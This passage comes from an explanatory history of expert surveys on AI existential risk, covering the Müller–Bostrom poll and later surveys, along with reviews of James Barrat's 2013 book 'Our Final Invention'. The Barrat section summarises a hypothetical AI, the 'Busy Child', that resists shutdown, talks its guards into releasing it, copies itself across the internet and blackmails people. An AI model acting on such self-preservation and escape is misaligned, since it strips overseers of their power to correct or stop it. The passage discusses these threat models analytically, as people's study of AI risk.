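Kruel also asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". Pat Hayes, a veteran of research on common-sense reasoning, replied, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin put it at 0.001, Brandon Rohrer at less than 1 per cent, and Peter Gacs at near 1 per cent. Michael Dyer, however, considered the loss of human dominance "a foregone conclusion" and thought people would avoid extinction only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who also appears in the series, took the danger far more seriously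 than most.

AI Impacts concludes that most respondents found extinction implausible. The replies support this, but they are hard to combine into a number, partly because of how Kruel defined his terms. "Badly done" meant a self-modifying AGI that was "not provably non-dangerous". Nobody knew how to prove that any AGI was non-dangerous, so the phrase covered nearly every AGI that people might build. Respondents who took the definition literally and answered "less than 1 per cent" were therefore saying that an AGI without any proof of safety would almost certainly not kill everyone. Some probably did not take it literally. William Uther replied that he did not think "'Terminator' style machines run amok" very likely, although the warning did not depend on hostile machines. Pei Wang, who was trying to build an AGI, objected to putting a probability on the question.

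### The poll of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom wanted numbers from a larger and more varied sample, so between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent an online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups.

| Group | Who they were | Invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Thessaloniki, 2011 | 88 | 43 | 49% |
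| AGI | Participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks, Oxford, December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

The groups had little in common. Many in the PT-AI group were theorists who doubted that progress in AI would be easy, whereas the AGI group hoped to build general intelligence. The Greek association admitted only published AI researchers, and the most-cited authors were largely senior people doing technical work. Some people belonged to two groups, and Müller and Bostrom counted their replies in both, so slightly fewer than 170 people may have taken part. Computer scientists gave 107 of the replies and philosophers gave 20.

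The questionnaire avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", because people associated those terms with particular camps. Müller and Bostrom instead coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They asked by what year respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability of HLMI, provided that science continued without major disruption. Next they asked respondents to assume that HLMI existed, and to estimate the chance that within two years, and within thirty, there would be machines that greatly surpassed every human in most professions. These are the median answers:

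| Group | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | HLMI, 90% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

Respondents as a whole gave even odds of human-level machines by 2040, as did the AGI group. The other three groups said 2048 or 2050. The gap is small for people with such different views of the field, which suggests that AGI enthusiasts were not the only ones who expected such machines within a working lifetime.

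The AGI group thought superintelligence 90 per cent likely within thirty years of HLMI, whereas the most-cited authors thought it 50 per cent likely. Few people in any group expected the very rapid intelligence explosion that Good had described. The most-cited authors put the chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI at 5 per cent, so they agreed with the Asilomar panel on that point. But their thirty-year estimate is hard to reconcile with the panel's advice to reassure the public.

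The median summarises the predicted dates better than the mean. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers could raise the mean further than early answers could lower it. The overall median for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081. In a group of 26, like the Greek one, a single person who answers 5000 instead of 2100 raises the mean by 112 years but barely moves the median. Neither figure includes the people who ticked "never", 7 for the 50 per cent date and 28 for the 90 per cent date. About one respondent in six therefore thought HLMI would never be 90 per cent likely.

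### Where "one in three" came from

The last main question was about the effect of HLMI on humanity in the long run. Respondents again assumed that it would exist and divided 100 per cent among five outcomes. Müller and Bostrom report the means:

| Group | Extremely good (%) | Good on balance (%) | Roughly neutral (%) | Bad on balance (%) | Extremely bad: existential catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
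| PT-AI | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| EETN | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| TOP100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Adding the last two figures in the bottom row gives 13 + 18 = 31 per cent, which the paper's abstract rounds to "about one in three". But the PT-AI and AGI groups supplied 43 + 72 = 115 of the 170 replies, or 68 per cent, and both gave gloomier answers than the rest. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors can be averaged separately, weighting each group by its number of replies:

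- Bad or extremely bad: the Greek group gave 13 + 6 = 19 per cent and the most-cited authors 13 + 8 = 21 per cent. The average is (26 × 19 + 29 × 21) ÷ 55 = 20 per cent, or one in five.
- Existential catastrophe alone: (26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 55 = 7 per cent.

The same calculation gives 36 per cent for the PT-AI group and 22 per cent for the AGI group. So people recruited at the two sets of conferences put the chance of an existential catastrophe about three times as high as the other researchers did.

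Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also write that the vast majority of the AGI group did technical work. A more likely explanation is that people who attend a conference on AGI and its risks already think the stakes are high. The AGI group gave the two extreme outcomes, good and bad, a combined probability of 52 per cent, compared with 28 per cent from the most-cited authors.

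The mean of 7 per cent may also be far from the typical respondent's answer. If nine people answer 1 per cent and one answers 60 per cent, the mean is 6.9 per cent but the median is 1 per cent. The paper gives medians for every forecast except this one, so readers can't rule out that a small worried minority accounts for much of the 7 per cent.

Even so, this is a high figure for a catastrophe on that scale. Müller had compared the risk to a 3 per cent chance of a plane crash, and the two less worried groups averaged more than twice that. The poll could not show that their estimates were right, but it let supporters of the warning cite mainstream researchers without inflating the figure to one in three.

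### Who did not answer

Nearly 70 per cent of the people invited did not reply, and those who thought the subject silly had the least reason to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, told Müller and Bostrom that even formulating such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time".

To find out whether others felt the same way, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the most-cited authors, and sent them personal emails urging them to respond. Only three did. Two of them were from the most-cited group, and both expected HLMI earlier than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that the replies did not support the worry that silent researchers expected later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. With so few replies,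 the check could hardly have detected the bias it was meant to find. They also reported its results only for dates, not for danger.

Twenty-nine of the 100 most-cited authors replied, and they put an average probability of 8 per cent on existential catastrophe. If the other 71 had all answered zero, the average for all 100 would have been 2.3 per cent (8 × 29 ÷ 100). If the non-respondents were more worried than the respondents, it would have been higher than 8 per cent. Nobody knows whether they were more or less worried, though Dreyfus's reply suggests they were less worried.

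The invitation may have made the problem worse. Bostrom and Müller signed it and told recipients that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle was "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". The PT-AI and AGI groups, which had the highest response rates, had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised. However, the invitation asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile.

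Some participants also complained. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page on the conference's website, collects their remarks. Mark Bishop suspected "an over-optimistic bias" in the sample and argued that competence in many separate professions would not add up to competence in most of them at once. Tom Ziemke thought it odd to make "non-believers" assume that HLMI would exist and then interpret their answers. The results partly support his objection. About 30 respondents ticked a box to say that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, yet only two of the 170 said that there would never be even a 10 per cent chance of it. Many of the 30 must therefore have given a year for HLMI even though they thought no method would contribute to it.

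The comments on danger show how far apart working researchers were:

- Stephen Muggleton wrote that fear of AI was "largely driven by sales of books and films", and that humanity would need all the intelligence it could engineer to deal with its other long-term problems.
- Wolfram Burgard, a roboticist, had "no fears in this regard".
- Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel, found recent successes "both exciting and somewhat concerning".
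- Tom Dietterich, another member of that panel, thought HLMI might be dangerous if it manipulated people into acting for it. He doubted that this would happen, because it would require several machines with different owners to collude.
- Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought control would be harder than for engineered biological systems. "It is time to grow up," he told his field.

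Benjamin Kuipers gave a reason to distrust every date in the poll. The mathematician David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics looked plausible in 1900 but not by 1935, because Kurt Gödel had proved a theorem that nobody had expected. Kuipers did not think Gödel's theorem was a barrier to AI, but he thought some equally unexpected discovery might be one.

### What later surveys found about the danger

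Katja Grace has since run much larger surveys. For the best known, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

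The mean from Grace and her colleagues' 2023 survey is best compared with the 7 per cent mean for existential catastrophe among Müller and Bostrom's Greek researchers and most-cited authors, because those groups are more like the people Grace surveyed. On that comparison, average concern among mainstream researchers more than doubled in ten years. Müller and Bostrom's overall mean of 18 per cent is close to the 2023 figure, but it includes the AGI conference. The rise is more striking because respondents in 2013 had to assume that HLMI would exist, which should have pushed their estimates up, and respondents in 2023 did not. But the 7 per cent figure is a weak baseline, because it comes from 55 people and most of those asked did not reply.

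The 2023 results also varied with the wording of the questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4 per cent for extinction within a hundred years. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey might have been biased towards alarm, much as critics had said of the 2013 poll. Grace and her colleagues had tested for bias in who took part, and she answered the main criticisms of her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, when the results of a 2024 round had yet to appear.

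A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. Karanam, a member of the team, answered the question in her title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not". This is consistent with a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who gives extinction that chance may still spend more time worrying about misinformation or the use of people's data, which are already happening.

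Opinion seems to have hardened since then. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result concerns policy and does not translate into a probability.

Individual estimates vary much more widely than any average suggests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 per cent. Reporters and campaigners tend to quote such people because they are well known or their estimates are unusual, so a list of them is weak evidence of what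 the profession thinks.

A recent poll by Kestin and Soares shows how much the choice of audience matters. In March 2026 they put a slightly altered version of the 2023 question to people at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk began, the median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the AI researchers' median. Most of the audience were not AI researchers, and the new wording asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But Kestin and Soares listed self-selection first among the likely reasons for the gap. Self-selection also affected the AGI group in 2012, though less strongly.

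### How the dates look in December 2026

In later surveys, the median date for human-level AI moved later and then earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces it from around mid-century in Müller and Bostrom's poll to 2061 in Grace's first survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The newest figures, from April and May 2026, come from a standing panel of experts described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

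| Asked in | Poll | What the machine has to do | Median year for even odds | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel | Pass the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Reach "human-level machine intelligence" | 2050 | 39 |
| 2011–12 | Kruel | Match people, perhaps unevenly, at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 | 23–24 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27–28 |
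| 2016 | Grace's first survey | Outperform people at every task | 2061 | 45 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Outperform people at every task | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work, at limited cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 24 |

Müller and Bostrom had warned that predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Four of the seven rows fit that pattern, including the two most recent, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any of them.

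The definitions differ too much for the dates to form a single trend. The 2026 panel's standard is much stricter than HLMI, and its date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Allowing for the other 20 per cent moves the date for even odds to the later 2050s. In 2023 a change of wording had a larger effect than ten years of progress. The two questions described nearly the same achievement, but *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the date for even odds was 2047 when Grace and her colleagues asked about automating every task and 2116 when they asked about every occupation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that getting one date from thousands of answers requires judgement, both in fitting a curve to each person's reply and in combining the curves.

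The 2013 poll's 10 per cent date, 2022, passed without HLMI, as should happen nine times out of ten if such dates are well judged. Whether HLMI has arrived since then depends on what "most human professions" means, which Müller and Bostrom later wished they had made clearer. If it means the jobs that most working people do, it includes nursing, cooking and building, which machines cannot take over as of December 2026, though they are far closer to taking over desk work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic, says it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say will stay beyond AI's abilities for long. Many people in 2013 would have called 2040 a rash forecast, but it now looks more likely to prove too late than too early.

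Kruel's question fits current AI better than the others because it left out physical work and allowed for uneven ability. His respondents gave 2035 as the date for even odds. Kestin and Soares point out that by early 2026, AI systems had performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected, and had contributed new results to theoretical physics. The AGI researchers of 2009, who had a reputation as enthusiasts, had not expected a machine to pass a nine-year-old's exams until 2030.

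Experts have continued to underestimate how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both specialists and people with strong forecasting records expected slower progress on three standard tests than occurred. In spring 2026, the institute's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, a model from Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

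According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a self-selected group of volunteers had forecast 2025's test results about correctly before the year got under way. Half of them expected machines to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030, and according to Epoch AI, three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their accuracy over one year does not prove them right about 2030 or about extinction, but it does show that enthusiasm alone is not a reason to dismiss the AGI group's 2013 forecasts. An unrepresentative group may be right about machines even if its views are a poor guide to what the profession believes.

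The respondents in 2013 did less well at predicting methods than dates. Müller and Bostrom asked them which approaches might contribute most to HLMI and let them choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first, with 48 per cent. Only 40 per cent chose neural networks, 37 per cent faster hardware and 36 per cent large datasets, although these are the three main ingredients of the systems that now make the respondents' dates look plausible.

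## What did the 2013 book Our Final Invention argue, and how was it reviewed?

*Our Final Invention*, by the documentary film-maker James Barrat, came out on 1 October 2013 and brought the warning about superintelligence to general readers. Barrat argued that superintelligent machines would probably wipe people out unless their makers prepared with great care, and that the makers were not preparing. Most reviewers praised the book, though some of the most enthusiastic had ties to the people in it. Even admirers found that it offered few solutions. Its weakest part is Barrat's explanation of why so many AI researchers did not share his alarm.

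### A film-maker among the AI builders

Barrat had spent twenty years making films for National Geographic, the BBC and other broadcasters, according to the podcaster Danaylov in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (2013). In 2000, for a film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Kurzweil and Brooks were optimistic about machines more intelligent than people, but Clarke was not. As Barrat recalled in Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), Clarke told him that people steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures, not the strongest or fastest, and that more intelligent machines would steer it instead. Barrat began asking AI builders what could go wrong, and wrote a book because he had too much material for a film.

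Barrat's best reporting concerns I. J. Good, the statistician who first described an intelligence explosion. Good had recently died, so Barrat went to Virginia to meet his friends. Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, remembered that he had changed his mind about ultraintelligent machines, and among his papers she found a biographical note he had written in 1998 for an award ceremony, which nobody had read aloud. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the book, describes the note. In it, Good recalled his 1965 claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He expected international competition to make a machine takeover unstoppable, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

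### The Busy Child

Barrat opens the first chapter with a story about an AI called the Busy Child, which runs on a supercomputer and rewrites its own program every few minutes, becoming 3 per cent more intelligent each time. Its makers have cut it off from the internet. After two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it has reasons to prevent its own shutdown and to gather resources, whatever its goal, so it starts looking for a way out.

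The arithmetic works if the gain from each rewrite stays at 3 per cent. A thousandfold increase then takes 234 rewrites, or one every twelve minutes for two days. If each gain were instead 1 per cent smaller than the one before (3 per cent, then 2.97, then 2.94), the machine would level off at about twenty times its starting intelligence, however long it ran. Barrat gives no evidence in the chapter for a constant rate, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues had accepted in 2010 that the easiest improvements come first.

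To explain how the machine might escape, Barrat asks readers to imagine being held prisoner by mice that can talk. The prisoner could offer the mice a recipe for cheese torte, longer lives, or protection from the cats, who are probably building a superintelligence of their own. If the machine's human guards gave in even once, it could hide copies of itself across the internet, seize electricity and water systems, and blackmail people into building whatever it wanted. At worst, it would have them build microscopic machines that copied themselves and consumed the planet.

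*Our Final Invention* contains two mistakes that don't affect its argument. Barrat writes that if each copy took a minute and a half, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours, but 68 billion takes only 36 doublings, or 54 minutes at that speed. He also refers to "Newton's second law of thermodynamics", a slip noticed by the reviewer in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013).

Barrat thought the machine could harm people without hating them, as farmers plough up the dens of field mice without disliking mice. He called it a fallacy to imagine a homicidal computer like HAL or Skynet, the military system in the *Terminator* films, and thought it just as irrational to expect one that loved its makers. He did not always avoid treating the machine as human, since his prison story relies on what a human prisoner would do. John (2016), in *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*, quotes a passage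 in which Yudkowsky rebukes Barrat for crediting a superintelligence with a human emotion.

In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, Barrat said the new part of his thinking was about the years before human-level AI, when he expected accidents and criminal uses. The AAAI panel had already predicted criminal uses in 2009, but it wanted to turn the public's attention from superintelligence to nearer problems, whereas Barrat saw those problems as early stages of the superintelligence problem. His technical concern was that neural networks are "black boxes" whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings nobody understands, so nobody can verify that they are safe. He expected such networks to play a big part in AGI, which was a minority view in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

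### The race to build it

Much of the book is about who wanted AGI and why. Barrat named Google, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and five smaller companies: Cycorp, Novamente, Numenta, Vicarious and Omohundro's firm, Self-Aware Systems. The commercial motive was that a machine equal to a human brain, at the price of a computer, would be "the most lucrative commodity in history", because a buyer could set thousands to work around the clock on new drugs or new weapons. The military motive was just as strong, and Barrat counted 56 countries that had battlefield robots or were developing them.

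These pressures are worse if AI can improve itself, because the first machine to do so would keep increasing its lead over all the others. Each competitor then has reason to hurry and skimp on safety for fear of coming second, even if no rival is close. A treaty would not remove this fear, since each side would suspect the other of cheating.

Barrat's evidence about particular companies was weaker. He insisted that Google must have an AGI project, although Peter Norvig, its director of research, denied it. The investor Peter McCluskey (2014), reviewing the book on his blog, pointed out that Barrat had shown only that Google would find AGI desirable. He thought the obvious conclusion was that Google did not yet believe it had the skill to work on AGI. In January 2014, less than four months after the book appeared, Google bought DeepMind, which was openly trying to build AGI. Barrat was soon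 right about Google's ambitions, but the purchase also fits McCluskey's explanation, since a company that already had the skill would have had less need to buy DeepMind. Of the seven organisations on Barrat's list, only Google went on to lead the field.

### Why weren't the researchers worried?

Barrat's main explanation was "normalcy bias", the tendency to assume that a disaster which has never happened never will. He described it in a December 2013 interview with Matt Miller, a *Washington Post* columnist. Miller (2013) wrote in *Artificial intelligence* that Barrat had talked to dozens of people in the field and found that everyone knew about the risk of runaway AI but nobody spent any time on it. Many assumed that builders could give machines human values, but when Barrat pressed them, most admitted that this was wishful thinking.

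He gave *Smithsonian* two more reasons. Some experts thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about, and many AI builders had DARPA contracts and did not want to raise issues they considered political.

The interviews reasonably support the claim about friendly machines. Brooks told Barrat that robots would be allies, and Kurzweil told him that people would merge with AI. Barrat also wrote, in a passage that John quotes, that only a minority of the AGI builders he met had read anything by MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or Omohundro. The rest could hardly have had a considered answer to the argument that AI was dangerous.

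Normalcy bias is much harder to establish from interviews. It may describe a researcher who accepts that disaster is likely and carries on as before, but not one who thinks that human-level AI is a century away or that self-improvement will be slow, because that researcher has a reason for not worrying, even if it is a bad one. The Asilomar panel had called for defences against AI crime before it knew of any, which is the opposite of normalcy bias. Barrat also told Miller, without giving names or figures, that an alarming number of highly placed people in AI had "bug out" houses where they could go if everything went wrong. This story counts against his own explanation, because anyone who buys a refuge has presumably thought about disaster.

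Barrat's choice of interviewees was another problem. John lists mostly people who had helped develop the warning, such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Vinge, and AGI enthusiasts such as Kurzweil and Ben Goertzel. Norvig is the clearest representative of mainstream AI. The mainstream's usual reply was that nobody knew how to build AGI, and people trying to build it were the least likely to raise that objection. When Kruel emailed researchers who had not chosen the subject, several disagreed with the warning rather than avoiding it, and put the chance of extinction at or near zero.

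McCluskey thought Barrat was "insufficiently curious" about such disagreement and too ready to treat critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In his experience, critics who ignored one step of Yudkowsky's argument had often considered and rejected another, and had concluded that the ignored step didn't matter. For example, someone who expects an AGI to take years to surpass people may see little point in debating whether it could talk its way out of a locked laboratory in its first week.

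### What Barrat wanted done

Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, gives the fullest account of the remedies the book discusses in *Is Skynet Inevitable?* Barrat thought confinement would fail because a superintelligence could persuade its gatekeepers to release it. He doubted that people would merge with AI in time, since many would refuse and an independent superintelligence would arrive first. He also rejected Joy's proposal to abandon the research, because rogue governments and criminals would continue it in secret. MIRI was trying to ensure that the first AGI was friendly, but most leading laboratories were oblivious to the problem.

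Bailey records no such objections to two engineering proposals. In Omohundro's "scaffolding", a safe AI helps people design a slightly more capable one, which they run only after proving that it is safe too. In the other, parts of the machine expire by default, so an intelligence explosion would soon run down. Scaffolding is hard to reconcile with Barrat's view of neural networks as black boxes, because if nobody can verify that a black box is safe, the process cannot get past its first stage.

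In the *Smithsonian* interview, Barrat also called for "an Asilomar Conference for A.I.", modelled on the biologists' meeting of 1975, and for a partnership between governments and companies, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. By his account, researchers working on recombinant DNA paused, met and agreed on basic precautions, such as not carrying DNA out of the laboratory on their shoes, and genetically modified crops followed without any known accidents. He did not mention that AI researchers had already met at Asilomar in 2009 and had come away largely reassured.

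He did identify the biggest obstacle, which was that Google and IBM would not want to share their secrets and the US Defense Department would not want to open its laboratories to China. The agency that funded most of the biologists could enforce their rules, but nobody had similar power over Google and the Chinese army. Biologists could also tighten or relax their rules as they learned, while the makers of the Busy Child would have had only two days to do so. The precedent therefore fits the accidents and misuse that Barrat expected on the way to AGI much better than it fits superintelligence.

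Other writers still made the comparison with recombinant DNA, for example in Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015). Blue and Hogan (2024) argued that campaigners on AI risk had copied the 1975 model's name and also its faults, including its reliance on a closed meeting of invited experts.

### The reviews

Miller was the most enthusiastic of the newspaper reviewers. He called the book "indispensable" and wanted President Obama to announce a commission on AI in his next State of the Union address. However, he quoted no AI researchers and relied on Barrat's account of what they believed. Luke Muehlhauser called the book a "thrilling detective story", but he was executive director of MIRI, one of its main subjects. Danaylov, whose podcast was about the singularity, considered it the best-researched reply to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*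 that he had read. Science News published a shorter, calmer review that called Barrat's treatment "thoughtful".

Bailey called the book "terrific" and noted that it ended with "no grand proposals" for regulating or banning AI. He also told his readers that Barrat considered Skynet "practically inevitable", which overstated Barrat's claim that extinction was likely if people failed to prepare. Barrat did think a superintelligence might attack people because it saw them as a threat, as Skynet does, but he had warned against picturing a machine that dislikes people. Even a favorable reviewer therefore described his argument in terms of the film he was trying to get away from. Barrat thought such films had "inoculated" the public against real concern, because in them the humans always win.

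Seth Baum, who had helped to poll AGI researchers in 2009, reviewed the book sympathetically but with reservations on Scientific American's guest blog. He disclosed at the start that he knew Barrat, who had sent him a free copy in the hope of a review, that the book cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. He praised the interviews and the clear explanations, but judged the book "quite weak" on solutions, saying that only about half a chapter covered what anyone could do. He suggested research on safe AI and measures to stop people from building dangerous AI, perhaps starting with a ban on high-frequency trading.

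Unlike Miller, Baum also told readers that "most AI researchers dismiss the idea of an AI takeover" and that even AGI researchers were divided. He did not share Barrat's certainty that trouble was coming. But he thought a major AI event was much more probable than a major asteroid impact, and that since NASA took asteroids seriously, somebody should take AI seriously too. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from craters and the orbits of known objects, whereas Baum's figure for AI was a personal judgement. He also compared AI in 2013 to climate change in the 1970s, when few researchers were worried, but climate scientists by then had years of measurements of rising carbon dioxide, and nobody had a similar measurement for the danger from AI.

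Two bloggers with long experience of computers were undecided about the book's argument. Fourmilab's reviewer distrusted the phrase "artificial intelligence" after hearing too many failed predictions, including Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. But computers had since mastered one supposedly impossible task after another, and he saw no reason why an intelligence explosion would not follow once a machine reached human level. In a 2014 review also titled *Our Final Invention*, Quicksilber's reviewer observed that glitches had become more common as computers grew more complicated. He wrote that this might mean AGI would be more likely to get out of control, or harder to build than either Kurzweil or Barrat expected.

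McCluskey wrote the most useful critical review, and he did not dismiss the danger. He thought the book's weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who had worked on AGI considered this too improbable to deserve much attention, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. Speed matters because a machine that improves slowly will have rivals, and people will have time to correct it. McCluskey also asked why Barrat wrote only for readers he could convince that doom was almost certain, since a reader who puts the chance that the first AGI will conquer the world at 1 per cent might still want to know whether that is worth worrying about.

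His other main question was whether a superintelligent machine would follow the letter of its instructions or work out what its makers had meant. If programmers define winning at chess by the rules for checkmate, turning the planet into a computer might help the machine win. They could instead tell it to ask a human arbiter whether it has won. Ordinary software cannot handle a concept like "human arbiter", but McCluskey thought that software clever enough to take over the world might. Today's language models handle such concepts easily, so he was right that advanced software could understand them. But Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could understand its makers' intentions without acting on them.

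John, a layman, also agreed that AI carried enormous risks, but he objected to how Barrat argued. He called the book a "rhetorical tract" and quoted about a dozen passages in which Barrat treats catastrophe as more or less settled. He compared this to the quasi-religious certainty that Barrat had criticised in Kurzweil's followers. John's review appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The institute's head, James Hughes, is among the experts in the book, and the institute's work is on Barrat's list of things that AGI builders had failed to read.

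None of these reviewers was a mainstream AI researcher, so the reviews are poor evidence of what the field thought of the book.

### Gary Marcus on the threat and the hype

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, came closest to being a scientific reviewer. He wrote about the book in *The New Yorker* on 24 October 2013, and the Oxford Martin School reproduced his article on its website. Marcus thought Barrat had made a strong case for being "at least a little worried". He wrote that machines would probably be smarter than people at nearly everything before the end of the century. He thought the important question was how to instil values in them, and that a century later nobody would much care how long they had taken to become smarter than people.

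Marcus did object to an idea Barrat had borrowed from Omohundro, that a sufficiently intelligent chess robot might want to build a spaceship. He called this glib, since Deep Blue had never shown "the slightest interest" in acquiring resources, but then partly withdrew the objection because machines' goals could change as they became smarter. Neither point fully answers Omohundro's argument, which was about systems far more general than Deep Blue. Omohundro's robot seeks resources in order to win at chess, so its goal doesn't change.

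Ten weeks later, Marcus seemed to argue the opposite. In *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, Marcus (2014) attacked *The New York Times* for its excited stories about "brainlike" computers that learn from experience. He wrote that the basic idea dated back to 1957, when the newspaper had also called it a revolution. He quoted Yann LeCun, the newly appointed head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who warned that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims and could not deliver.

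Marcus had also tried a Stanford program that used deep learning to judge whether film reviews were favourable. He gave it a review of *American Hustle* that called the film sloppy and overlong but said it sent audiences out "on a cloud of rapture". The program rated the review very negative. His collaborator Ernest Davis typed in "This is not a book to be ignored", and the program rated that negative as well. Marcus concluded that if this was the best that AI could offer, a machine that could read a newspaper as well as a person was a long way off.

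The two articles are consistent because one is about what will happen when machines surpass people and the other is about how soon that will be. Marcus had taken both positions in the October article, which began by complaining that some of the enthusiasm about AI was premature. He wrote that Kurzweil expected human-level AI in less than two decades and that his own estimate was at least double that. A person can believe a danger is forty years away and still want to prepare for it, particularly if the preparation might take decades.

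He made the connection explicit in PBS's interview *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He said there was some reason to think the frightening stories were fanciful, but no proof, so people should start investing in safety "sooner rather than later". By December 2014, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had also issued warnings. Marcus (2014) replied in *The Wall Street Journal*, in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet*, that they had a point, but that the threat to humanity was decades away and people were already giving automated systems a great deal of power. He said computers couldn't learn a new video game the way a teenager can. Electronic Design's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014) answered that DeepMind's software had already mastered several old video games.

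Marcus told PBS that a machine able to talk about anything, like the operating system in the film *Her*, was probably 30 to 50 years away. People were having such conversations with chatbots within ten years, and those chatbots ran on deep learning, which he had expected to be of limited help with language. His advice to start early did not depend on his dates, and the faster progress made it better advice than he knew.

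### Other books, and what Barrat did next

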